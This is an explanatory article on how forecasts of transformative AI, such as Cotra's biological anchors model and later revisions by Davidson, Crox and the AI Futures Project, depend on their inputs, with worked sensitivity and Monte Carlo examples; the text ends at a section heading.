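# How sensitive forecasts of transformative AI are to their assumptions, and when their probabilities should guide decisions

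## What a timeline model calculates

A timeline model turns stated assumptions about artificial intelligence (AI) into a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches some milestone. The best-known example dates from 2020, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, asked its analyst Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. A real chance of arrival within 10 to 20 years would justify the foundation spending more on AI risk and aiming grants at today's researchers and methods instead of at schoolchildren who might enter the field in 2045.

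Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she quantified this as economic growth ten times faster than now, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. Other forecasters choose other milestones, and their dates can differ by decades for that reason alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

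The models in this family forecast the milestone indirectly, through computing power. Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network. The network attempts a task many times, and after each batch of attempts a program adjusts the network's parameters, which are its numerical weights. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than one of 10^23.

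Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, so training compute alone understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

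The case for treating compute as the main constraint on AI is partly historical. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual guide to Cotra's report, points out that many network designs that succeeded in the 2010s had existed for decades and became competitive only once researchers had more computing power. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and ideas lack. But in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, notes that a developer also needs a way to give the network an enormous number of tries at the task that matters, and that this could prove prohibitively difficult.

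### Two curves that meet

A timeline model can be drawn as two curves on a chart, with years on the horizontal axis and FLOP, on a logarithmic scale, on the vertical axis. One curve shows the training compute that transformative AI would need with each year's algorithms, and it falls as algorithms improve. The other shows the most compute that any single developer could afford for one training run, and it rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The model's date for transformative AI is the year in which the curves cross.

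The arithmetic is simpler if the requirement stays still. Count the algorithmic gains on the affordable side, as effective compute, and the requirement becomes a flat line; the crossing falls in the same year. Call the compute requirement R, the effective compute of today's largest training run C, and the yearly growth of effective compute, in orders of magnitude, g. After T years the largest run has grown to C × 10^(gT). Setting that equal to R and solving for T gives

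T = log10(R/C) / g

If R is 10^33 FLOP, C is 10^27 FLOP and g is 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, the largest run is six orders of magnitude below the requirement, and closing that gap takes 6/0.4, or 15 years.

Effective compute is the product of dollars spent, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Since logarithms turn products into sums, its growth rate g is the sum of the growth rates of these three factors. A factor that doubles every d years adds 0.30/d orders of magnitude a year to g.

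Most of the work in building a timeline model is estimating R, the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI. Current spending and hardware prices are recorded, and their trends give at least a starting point for extrapolation. But nobody has trained a transformative AI, so R has to be estimated by analogy.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra used the human brain as an analogy, as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had before her. They had estimated the brain's operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about the time when a comparable computer became cheap. Their method left out the work of finding the program, without which a computer able to run a mind is of little use. Cotra added an estimate of what it takes to find that program by training. She released the work in 2020 as a draft, and the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), described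 the particular numbers as "very much in flux".

Cotra began with the brain's computation, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated in a separate report. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten floating-point operations, which gives a total of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Processes inside the neurons could add to this, but synapses outnumber neurons a thousand to one, so a neuron's interior would have to do over a thousand times as much computation as a synaptic firing to dominate the total. Cotra told Filan that she considered the brain estimate the most important number in the model, because every anchor depends on it. Sceptics usually reply that such an impressive organ must be doing more computation somewhere. *Biological Anchors*, a long post on Scott Alexander's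 blog Astral Codex Ten about Cotra's report, gives Carlsmith's range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Cotra then adjusted her estimate for the brain to get the size of an artificial network. She reckoned that human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones by a couple of orders of magnitude (a camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and resolves less detail). But a transformative system need not do everything a person does, which she thought might reduce the requirement by one order of magnitude. Together, these adjustments raised the estimate tenfold, to a network that performs 10^16 FLOP per second when it runs. At about ten operations per parameter, such a network has around 10^15 parameters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10^11.

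Training that network takes far more computation than running it. Cotra used scaling laws, which describe how the data a network needs grows with its size, to estimate that training would take about H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the effective horizon length, or how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on each word as soon as it predicts it, while a network learning the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. For scientific research, the wait could be months or years. Cotra measured H in subjective seconds and considered values from 1 to 10^9. A subjective second is the time in which the system processes as much data as a person does in one second.

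This step leaves the widest gap between estimates in Cotra's report, and according to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis. The compute requirement depends heavily on whether long tasks break down into short ones. A network that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without practising on a million essays. If research works the same way, a short horizon is enough and the requirement falls by several orders of magnitude. Karnofsky thought that Cotra's treatment tended to overestimate the requirement.

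The remaining steps concern the other curve. For algorithmic progress, Cotra started from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed that efficiency would double more slowly for transformative AI, a harder and less familiar problem, taking two to three years each time. For hardware, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. For spending, she expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. One precedent for spending on that scale was the Manhattan Project, which cost about half a percent of American GDP in its peak years.

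At these rates, algorithms contribute about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, hardware 0.12 and spending 0.15, so g is 0.39. A billion dollars in 2025 buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the projected price, and a fourfold algorithmic gain since 2020 raises that to about 1.6 × 10^27 of effective compute. The 15-year example above is therefore close to Cotra's own assumptions for a requirement of 10^33. But g drops to about 0.25 once spending reaches its ceiling, because spending can then grow only as fast as GDP, which she put at 3% a year.

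### Six anchors and their weights

Forecasters estimate the compute requirement from a reference quantity called an anchor. Three anchors are based on the brain-sized network, one for each range of horizon lengths. Cotra added three that estimate the requirement in other ways.

The lifetime anchor equates the training run with childhood. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for the roughly 10^9 seconds it takes to grow up performs 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor assumes that developers must repeat the whole search that produced the brain. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons, with about 10^20 animals alive at any moment. If each animal performs 10^5 FLOP per second, as a nematode worm does, the total is 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor falls between these two. It assumes a system that computes as much as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has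 bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, and that learns from very long trials.

The table sets the basic estimates, as Astral Codex Ten reports them, beside the medians that Epoch AI reports.

| Anchor | What stands in for the training run | Basic estimate (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Trials of 1 to 10^3 subjective seconds | 10^30 | 10^32 | 20% or 15% |
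| Genome | Genome-sized set of parameters, very long trials | 10^33 | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Trials of 10^3 to 10^6 subjective seconds | 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Trials of 10^6 to 10^9 subjective seconds | 10^36 | 10^37 | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | More than any anchor implies | – | – | 10% |

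The two columns of FLOP are more consistent than they look. For the neural network anchors, the basic estimates correspond to the bottom of each horizon range and the medians lie near the middle. For the lifetime anchor, 10^24 is the raw count for a brain, while 10^28 includes a penalty for machines that learn less efficiently than children. The two sources do conflict on the weights. Astral Codex Ten gives 20% to the short horizon and 15% to the long one, while Epoch AI, whose guide had detailed feedback from Cotra, gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one. Both give the three neural network anchors a combined 65%.

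The six weights sum to only 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

She told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise, and that nearly all the criticism she received concerned them. She started with equal weights, then marked down the lifetime anchor because networks had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task, and the genome anchor because nobody had had much success with anything like that route. She also marked down any path on which transformative AI was already cheap, because somebody would have built it if it cost a million dollars. At $30 billion, she no longer thought its absence was much evidence against that price. Equal weights would have left the median about where it was, but she conceded that they gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years, the part of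 the distribution that mattered most to her employer.

### From weights to a probability

Each anchor, put through the formula alone, gives a date. Six anchors give six dates, and averaging them would produce a year that none of the six hypotheses supports. Cotra's model keeps them apart and adds up probabilities instead. Write E(y) for the effective compute that a developer can afford in year y, R_i for the requirement under anchor i, and w_i for that anchor's weight, which is roughly the probability that it describes the cheapest route that works. Then

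P(affordable by year y) = sum over all anchors of w_i × P(R_i ≤ E(y))

If we treat each anchor's median as exact and use the 20% and 15% weights, the probability is 5% once affordable effective compute passes 10^28 FLOP, enough for the lifetime anchor. It rises to 25% at 10^32 with the short-horizon network, 35% at 10^33 with the genome anchor, 65% at 3 × 10^34 with the medium horizon, and 80% at 10^37 with the long horizon. The evolution anchor would raise it to its maximum of 90%, because the remaining 10% is assigned to requirements above every anchor. The growth rates then determine the year in which compute reaches each level.

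In the full model the steps blur into a smooth curve, because each requirement is itself a distribution several orders of magnitude wide. Taken together, the possible requirements span about 22 orders of magnitude. The resulting distribution gives a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 so as not to suggest more precision than she had. (The date has aged badly: Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, chiefly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.)

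These are probabilities that someone could afford the training run, which Cotra used as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI might arrive earlier, if several specialised systems transform the economy before anyone can train a single general one, or later, if the compute is available but suitable data and training environments are not. Filan pointed out that 10^30 FLOP would take about 10^5 days on a machine that performs 10^20 FLOP a second. Cotra replied that developers can process much of the data in parallel, though she was less sure of this for the largest requirements. Overall, she thought the model overstates the probability for the next few years, when there is little time to overcome unforeseen obstacles, and understates it for the distant future, by when researchers will probably have found cheaper methods.

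### Models that include automated research

In Cotra's model, growth rates do not depend on how capable AI has become. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in his Full Takeoff Model of 2023. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes Davidson's model in its review of earlier approaches. Like Cotra, Davidson took the compute requirement from biological anchors, but he split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, the total research effort grows. The model converts that effort into better software using an equation from growth economics in which each advance takes more effort than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. In the simple formula, this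 means g is no longer constant and can rise as the largest run approaches R. With Davidson's original inputs, the model gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the milestone the AI Futures Project uses in its comparison.

GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also combines a training requirement from biological anchors with a feedback loop in which partly automated research speeds up further progress. With its median inputs, its forecast for AGI is 2034.

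The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps the feedback loop but estimates the compute requirement from trends in what AI systems can do, instead of from the brain. Cotra had considered extrapolating from such trends and rejected it because people could not agree on what to plot. She had heard some measure progress by the share of jobs automated and conclude that AGI was a thousand years off, while others checked off vision, hearing and language and concluded that it was nearly here. The AI Futures Project argues that the time horizon is now a better measure. This is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes such measurements for coding tasks. The modellers extrapolate them to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, to estimate the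 effective compute it requires. They allow for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research. They also let the horizon grow faster than exponentially, a choice that other forecasters dispute.

An Automated Coder is an earlier and narrower milestone than transformative AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later stages of the model extend the calculation to AI that chooses research directions as well as the best human researchers, and then to superintelligence. Some of the inputs come from data, and the modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

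The AI Futures Project's 2026 version combines three forecasts in a weighted mixture, rather than relying on time horizons alone as before. The forecasts are based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Uplift gets the most weight because the modellers have a clearer idea of how much of it would correspond to an Automated Coder, although time horizons are easier to measure.

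## Changing one input at a time

The simplest test of a timeline model is to change one input at a time and see how far the forecast date moves. Statisticians call this a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The analyst first runs the model with its published inputs and notes the date. Then, for each input, the analyst runs the model at the lowest and highest values that someone could defend with evidence, keeping the other inputs at their published values. The analyst can then rank the inputs by the number of years between the two dates each one produces.

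How much an input matters depends both on how strongly the forecast date responds to it and on how uncertain its value is. Moving every input by the same 10% would be easier, but the ranking would be misleading because it would ignore the second factor. An estimate of the compute requirement could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, while no forecast of long-run GDP growth is that far off. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubts that her report should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

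### Why growth rates and requirements differ in power

The formula T = log10(R/C) / g can be written as T = G/g, where G = log10(R/C) is the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run and the requirement.

If R is ten times too high, G is too large by one and T is too long by 1/g years. The error in T is the same whether the gap is four orders of magnitude or fourteen.

Suppose R is right but effective compute grows at a different rate, h. The wait becomes G/h, which is the old wait multiplied by g/h. If growth is twice as fast as the modeller assumed, the wait halves, from ten years to five or from 50 to 25. An error in g therefore multiplies the whole wait, unlike an error in R, which adds or removes a fixed number of years per order of magnitude.

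The derivative of T with respect to g is −G/g², so a small error in g moves the date more when growth is slow. With a gap of ten orders of magnitude, an error of 0.01 in g moves the date by about eight months if g is 0.39 and about one month if g is 1.03.

In 2020, Cotra faced a gap of roughly ten orders of magnitude, since GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train and two of her anchors gave a basic estimate of 10^33. According to a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of her forecast, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and Epoch AI later measured growth of 10.7x a year. The logarithms of these yearly multiples give g.

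- At 3.6x a year, g is 0.556. The wait is 10/0.556, or 18.0 years, and each order of magnitude in R is worth 1.8 years.
- At 10.7x a year, g is 1.029. The wait is 9.7 years, and each order of magnitude in R is worth 1.0 year.

The error in the growth rate shifts the forecast by 8.3 years. At the slower growth rate, Cotra would have had to overestimate the requirement, R, by 4.6 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 40,000) to shift it by the same amount.

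The figure of 3.6 is doubtful. The same post also uses it for Epoch's estimate of growth in physical compute, which excludes gains from algorithms. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, puts that model's original growth in effective compute at about 2.5x a year. At 2.5x the wait is 25.1 years, and the error in growth shifts the forecast by more than 15 years.

Constant growth of 3.6x a year from 2020 would close the gap in 2038. Cotra's report gives later dates than this formula because it assumes that spending growth slows, first after 2025 and again at the ceiling of 1% of GDP. With American GDP at about $20 trillion, that ceiling starts at $200 billion, and her projected budget reaches it in the early 2040s. An extra order of magnitude in R therefore adds 2.6 years at Cotra's rates for the late 2020s and 2030s, but about four years after spending reaches the ceiling.

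### A worked ranking

The growth rate g is the sum of the rates for algorithms, hardware and spending, so an error in any one of them causes a proportionally smaller error in g. The table changes one input at a time in the simple formula, starting from a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, a largest run of 10^23 FLOP and Cotra's rates after 2025. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years (the middle of her range), the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two years. With no ceiling on spending, the wait is 25.6 years.

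| Input | Range | Wait (years) | Spread (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length, which sets R | Short (10^30 FLOP) to long (10^36 FLOP) | 17.9 to 33.2 | 15.3 |
| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 13 to 36 months | 18.2 to 26.9 | 8.7 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 18 months to 4 years | 21.2 to 28.9 | 7.7 |

The range for algorithms covers the studies Cotra consulted. The range for hardware runs from a common version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power gets steadily cheaper, to the slower pace that Astral Codex Ten reports for the years just before her forecast.

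Horizon length has the largest effect on the forecast. Each order of magnitude shifts the date by only 2.6 years, but the range covers six of them. The technical reviewers also concentrated their objections on this input. Algorithmic efficiency has the second-largest effect. Cotra's value is near the slow end of its range, so nearly all of the plausible movement is towards an earlier date.

### Two revisions of Cotra's spreadsheet

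Cotra published a spreadsheet with her report so readers could substitute their own inputs. Scott Alexander used it in a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, changing the anchor weights and four other inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Alexander | Pull on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5% on lifetime, 10% on genome, 10% on evolution | Nothing on genome, 20% on each of the other five | Both ways |
| Most that a developer would spend | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP | Later |
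| GDP growth | 3% a year | 2% a year | Later |
| Time for algorithmic efficiency to double | 2 to 3 years | 1.5 years | Earlier |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | Later |

The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which Alexander considered a small shift for so many changes. Four of the six anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070. Under the long-horizon and evolution anchors, transformative AI would probably not arrive this century, though the long-horizon anchor still gave a 40% chance by 2100.

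The new weights probably changed the median little. Cotra puts 35% of the weight on anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon network, and 65% once that network is included. Alexander's totals are 40% and 60%. The 50% mark falls within the medium-horizon anchor under both sets of weights, even though Alexander quadrupled the weight on the anchor that requires the least compute and doubled it on the one that requires the most. He observed in 2026 that the extreme anchors nearly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's estimates. He couldn't tell whether this was the method working as intended or good luck.

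The remaining changes offset one another less completely. Faster algorithmic progress made the forecast date earlier, while the lower ceiling, slower GDP growth and slower hardware progress made it later. Lowering the ceiling tenfold cuts affordable compute tenfold in every year the ceiling binds, which alone delays the date by about four years at the growth rates Cotra assumed for that period. Because Alexander reported only the combined result, it's hard to say how much the other inputs contributed. A net shift of 13 years could result from several larger shifts in opposite directions, which is why it helps to reset each input before changing the next.

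Later in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, now of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, revised the same model and got a median of 2036. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also assumed a smaller network, which would need about a third as much computation to run as the brain, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much. He cut the evolution anchor to 3% and the genome anchor to 1%, and moved weight to the lifetime anchor and the three neural network anchors. Only one of his main disagreements with Cotra pointed to later dates. He expected the price of compute to halve every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5, but by the end of 2023 he thought he had probably been wrong about that.

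His revision moved the late part of the distribution much further than the early part. The year by which the model gives a 10% chance went from about 2032 to about 2025, the median from 2052 to 2036, and the 75% mark from about 2085 to 2052. Counted from 2020, each wait is roughly half as long as before. Faster growth shortens long waits by more years than short ones, but the changes to the requirement and the weights also contributed. After spending reaches its ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute takes longer, so a network that needs less compute saves the most time late in the century. The evolution anchor also matters mainly in that period.

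Hobbhahn and Alexander used almost the same rate of algorithmic progress, but their medians were 29 years apart. All of that difference came from the other inputs, and each had defensible reasons for those choices. Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra had entered several growth rates as single fixed values. Astral Codex Ten points out that Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra when he argued for faster algorithmic progress. But much of each revision replaced one judgement with another, in some cases about quantities that nobody could yet observe.

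### Replacing assumed growth with measured growth

By 2025, five years of data had accumulated since Cotra's report. Crox replaced two inputs in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, in which AI speeds up its own development. His milestone was full economic automation, meaning that AI could profitably do any task people were doing in 2020, with at most a year spent adapting workplaces to it.

The first change was to growth. Crox used Epoch AI's estimates that the physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient, for a total of roughly 12x a year. (The figure of 10.7x comes from a slightly lower estimate for physical compute.)

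Crox's second change was to lower the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had judged that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox used this to work out how much more compute it would take to reach 100%, starting from about 10^27 FLOP for the late-2024 systems.

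He ran the model with each change separately and then with both, which makes his exercise more informative than a single revised date.

| | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Growth rates from Epoch AI | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Each change brings the date forward by less when the other has already been made. Lowering the requirement brings it forward by eight years at Davidson's growth rates and by six at Epoch's. The formula predicts this, because each order of magnitude takes fewer years when growth is faster. Adding the two separate effects would therefore overstate the combined effect by about two years.

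The formula fits the slow-growth case better than the fast one. Lowering the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude should bring the forecast date forward by 9.3 years at growth of 2.5x a year, but by only 3.4 years at 12x, where the model gave six. One likely reason for the difference is that Davidson capped training at 10% of the world's computing hardware. Once training reaches the cap, compute grows more slowly, as it does in Cotra's model after spending hits its ceiling.

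In Astral Codex Ten's simpler account, Davidson's median was 2043, and using Epoch's growth numbers moved it to 2030. Crox started from 2040, and changing the growth rates alone moved the forecast only to late 2034. His 2030 is an average of three scenarios that vary the requirement as well as the growth rates and give dates of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. Measured growth therefore explains perhaps half of the revision, and Crox considered the other half more debatable. He based his 2.5% on tests of AI systems on research engineering problems and on interviews with researchers, and he thought values from 1% to 10% were reasonable.

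Crox also found an input that hardly affected the forecast. In Davidson's model, spending on semiconductors grows faster once investors recognize the value of advanced AI. When he raised this later growth rate from 19% to 40% a year, the transition came only about four months sooner, because the faster growth starts shortly before the transition and has little time to compound.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

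The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's model, despite all its anchors and weights, depended on one or two inputs. His main candidate was Moore's law. If computers keep getting cheaper, almost any computing requirement eventually becomes affordable, even one that amounts to rerunning evolution, and most of the report's detail then makes little difference to its forecast.

He supported this by varying the improvement in FLOP per dollar and seeing how the probability of transformative AI by 2100 changed. The probability was 78% with all the improvement Cotra projected, 52% with roughly three orders of magnitude of improvement, and 34% with no improvement over the computers of 2020.

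The probability changes by six or seven percentage points for each order of magnitude. That is about the change to expect from a model that spreads its requirements over some 20 orders of magnitude, so the results don't look pathological. They also concern the end of the century. At Cotra's rate, hardware takes about 25 years to improve by three orders of magnitude, so a limit of three orders of magnitude would not change any probability before 2045. Someone choosing what to fund in 2020 could mostly ignore that limit. Alexander's own objection, in Astral Codex Ten, is that Moore's law is one background assumption among many, and that it is still useful for a model to calculate what follows if it holds.

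With hardware frozen, Moore's law could not have contributed to the 34%, and nostalgebraist traced it to Cotra's separate forecast of algorithmic progress. When he looked up the evidence for that forecast, he found her statement that she had spent the least time on it of the model's four main components. He approved of her saying so but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

In 2026, Alexander judged that nostalgebraist had been "spiritually correct", even though Moore's law was not the problem. AI seemed on course to reach human level before Moore's law ran out, so the law's limits hardly mattered. But a complicated model had indeed rested on a rough guess about one input, which nostalgebraist had raised almost as an aside.

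### How algorithmic progress did the damage

Alexander compares the individual forecasts with Epoch's figures. Cotra and Davidson came close on company spending and the price of compute. They left out the growing length of training runs, but this was a smaller error than underestimating algorithmic progress. They assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year (0.11 orders of magnitude), while Epoch measured 200% (0.48). This difference accounts for more than half of the shortfall in g if the original models grew at 2.5x a year, and for about three quarters if they grew at 3.6x.

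Making this correction alone in the worked example raises g from 0.39 to 0.75, cuts the wait from 25.6 years to 13.4, and moves the date from 2045 to 2033. Alexander likewise judges that correcting only algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to the dates that seemed plausible in 2026. This assumes that Cotra would have left her other inputs unchanged, but a modeller who gets a startlingly early date may re-examine them.

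Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. That estimate came from six image-recognition networks, released between 2012 and 2019, that had to match the performance of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. As support, she cited commercial software for a family of optimisation problems, which had halved its solution time every 13 months over 21 years, and an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

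She assumed a slower rate for several reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but they can't do that for transformative AI because nobody has trained a transformative model to improve on. Progress would have to come from methods that researchers developed for other tasks. It might also require separate advances in language, vision and movement, which might not arrive together. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected some readers to adjust in the other direction.

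Cotra's adjustment accounts for just under a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the rest was already in the study. The study's halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, so she would still have been far below 200% if she had used it unchanged. Alexander and Hobbhahn used rates close to the study's in 2022, so they inherited the study's part of the error.

Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By the later 2010s, matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains, while much more room for improvement remained at the frontier of AI. Cotra had expected slower progress on harder problems, but on this evidence progress on them is faster.

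Epoch's figure is also less certain than a measurement of hardware prices. It rests on limited data, combines results from different tests, and can't fully separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. But the true rate would have to be far below 200% for the original forecast to hold.

Cotra could have learned from a one-at-a-time test in 2020 that this input deserved more of her time. Varying it across the halving times in her own sources moved the date by almost nine years, slightly more than varying hardware did. The test could not have produced the date that the later data imply, because an improvement of 200% a year corresponds to a halving time of less than eight months, and the shortest in any of her sources was 13 months.

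## Giving every input a range of values

A one-at-a-time test shows how far the date moves if one input is wrong and all the others are right. Usually several are wrong at once, and their effects don't simply add up. Suppose a forecast assumes a gap of 10 orders of magnitude and growth of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, so the wait is 12.5 years. If the gap is 13 instead, the wait is 3.75 years longer. If growth is 0.6 instead, the wait is 4.2 years longer. With both changes, the wait is 13/0.6, or 21.7 years, which is 9.2 years longer, while the separate effects add up to only 7.9.

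Statisticians call the difference an interaction. It arises because slower growth makes every order of magnitude take longer, including the three extra ones. The two changes in Crox's recalculation interacted for the same reason. A one-at-a-time test can't detect interactions, and it also gives no probabilities. Moving each input by the same amounts in both directions gives waits from 8.75 to 16.7 years, but it doesn't show how likely a wait outside that range is.

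### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation deals with both problems. The modeller replaces the single value of each input with a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the date, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. One run might use a gap of 12.1 and growth of 0.66, which gives a wait of 18.3 years, and the next might use 8.3 and 0.95, which gives 8.7 years. The share of runs with a date of 2040 or earlier is the model's probability of transformative AI by 2040.

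With 10,000 runs, random variation in the draws gives that probability a standard error of at most half a percentage point. More runs reduce this error but don't correct a badly chosen distribution.

With only two inputs, we can estimate the result by hand. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from their average, is 3 for the gap and 0.2 for growth. A first-order approximation treats the formula T = G/g as a straight line near its central values and multiplies each standard deviation by the slope for that input.

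- The slope for the gap is 1/g, or 1.25 years per order of magnitude. Multiplied by 3, this gives 3.75 years.
- The slope for growth is G/g², or 15.6 years per unit of growth. Multiplied by 0.2, this gives 3.1 years.

If the two inputs are independent, their errors partly cancel, so the combined spread is less than the sum of their separate spreads. The variances, or squared standard deviations, add up to 14.1 + 9.8 = 23.8. The combined standard deviation is the square root of that, 4.9 years. The gap accounts for 59% of the combined variance and growth for 41%.

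A modeller who fixes growth at 0.8 gets a spread of only 3.75 years and would attribute all of it to the gap. Fixing growth changes some of the probabilities more than others. The table uses a normal distribution for the gap and a lognormal distribution, which can't go below zero, for growth.

| Wait | Growth fixed at 0.8 | Growth drawn from a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 2.3% | 3.0% |
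| 10 years or less | 25% | 28% |
| More than 20 years | 2.3% | 10.5% |

Fixing growth at a single value removes most of the chance of a very long wait but hardly changes the chance of a short one. This is because the wait is calculated by dividing by growth, g, so a fall in g from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 12.5 years, while a rise to 1.2 removes only about four.

### Dividing the variance among the inputs

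The straight-line approximation leaves out the interaction and becomes less accurate as the distributions widen. Sobol indices are the general method. To find an input's first-order index, an analyst holds that input at one value, averages the date over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of the input. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the date. It equals the share of the variance that learning the input's true value would remove on average.

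With the distributions in the table, the spread is 5.3 years instead of 4.9. The first-order indices are 56.9% for the gap and 39.5% for growth, and the remaining 3.6% comes from their interaction. An input's total index also includes all its interactions, so the totals are 60.5% for the gap and 43.1% for growth. They sum to more than 100% because both include the same interaction. The approximation was close in this example, but interactions can be much larger in a model with feedback loops and spending ceilings, where an input with a low first-order index may still matter a lot in combination with others.

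### Growth rates entered as single numbers

Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but entered the trends in hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as single values. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hobbhahn calls the model overconfident because these trends are "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

His own revision had the same fault because it kept the fixed values, and he used his judgement to compensate. The years in which the probability reached 10% and 75% were about 27 years apart in the revised model and 30 years apart in his personal forecast. But he was also allowing for wars, pandemics and financial crises, so the difference doesn't show the effect of the fixed values alone.

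Scott Alexander adds in the same post that Cotra's model assigned less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the 2026 median. He thinks it plausible that a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for the trends would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and assigned more probability to very early dates.

The simple formula supports him on the early dates. With the gap still at 10, a standard deviation of 3, and Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025, the chance of a wait of 15 years or less is 8%. If algorithmic progress varies evenly across the rates in her sources, which correspond to halving times of 13 to 36 months, the chance doubles to 16%. This is mainly because her single value was near the slow end of that range.

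But algorithmic progress accounts for only about 12% of the variance in this calculation, and the gap accounts for the other 88%. Cotra's actual distribution for the requirement was wider than the one used here, which would make the share from algorithms even smaller. A formal analysis in 2020 would probably have led her to work more on the compute requirement, where she had already spent much of her time.

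### Inputs that move together

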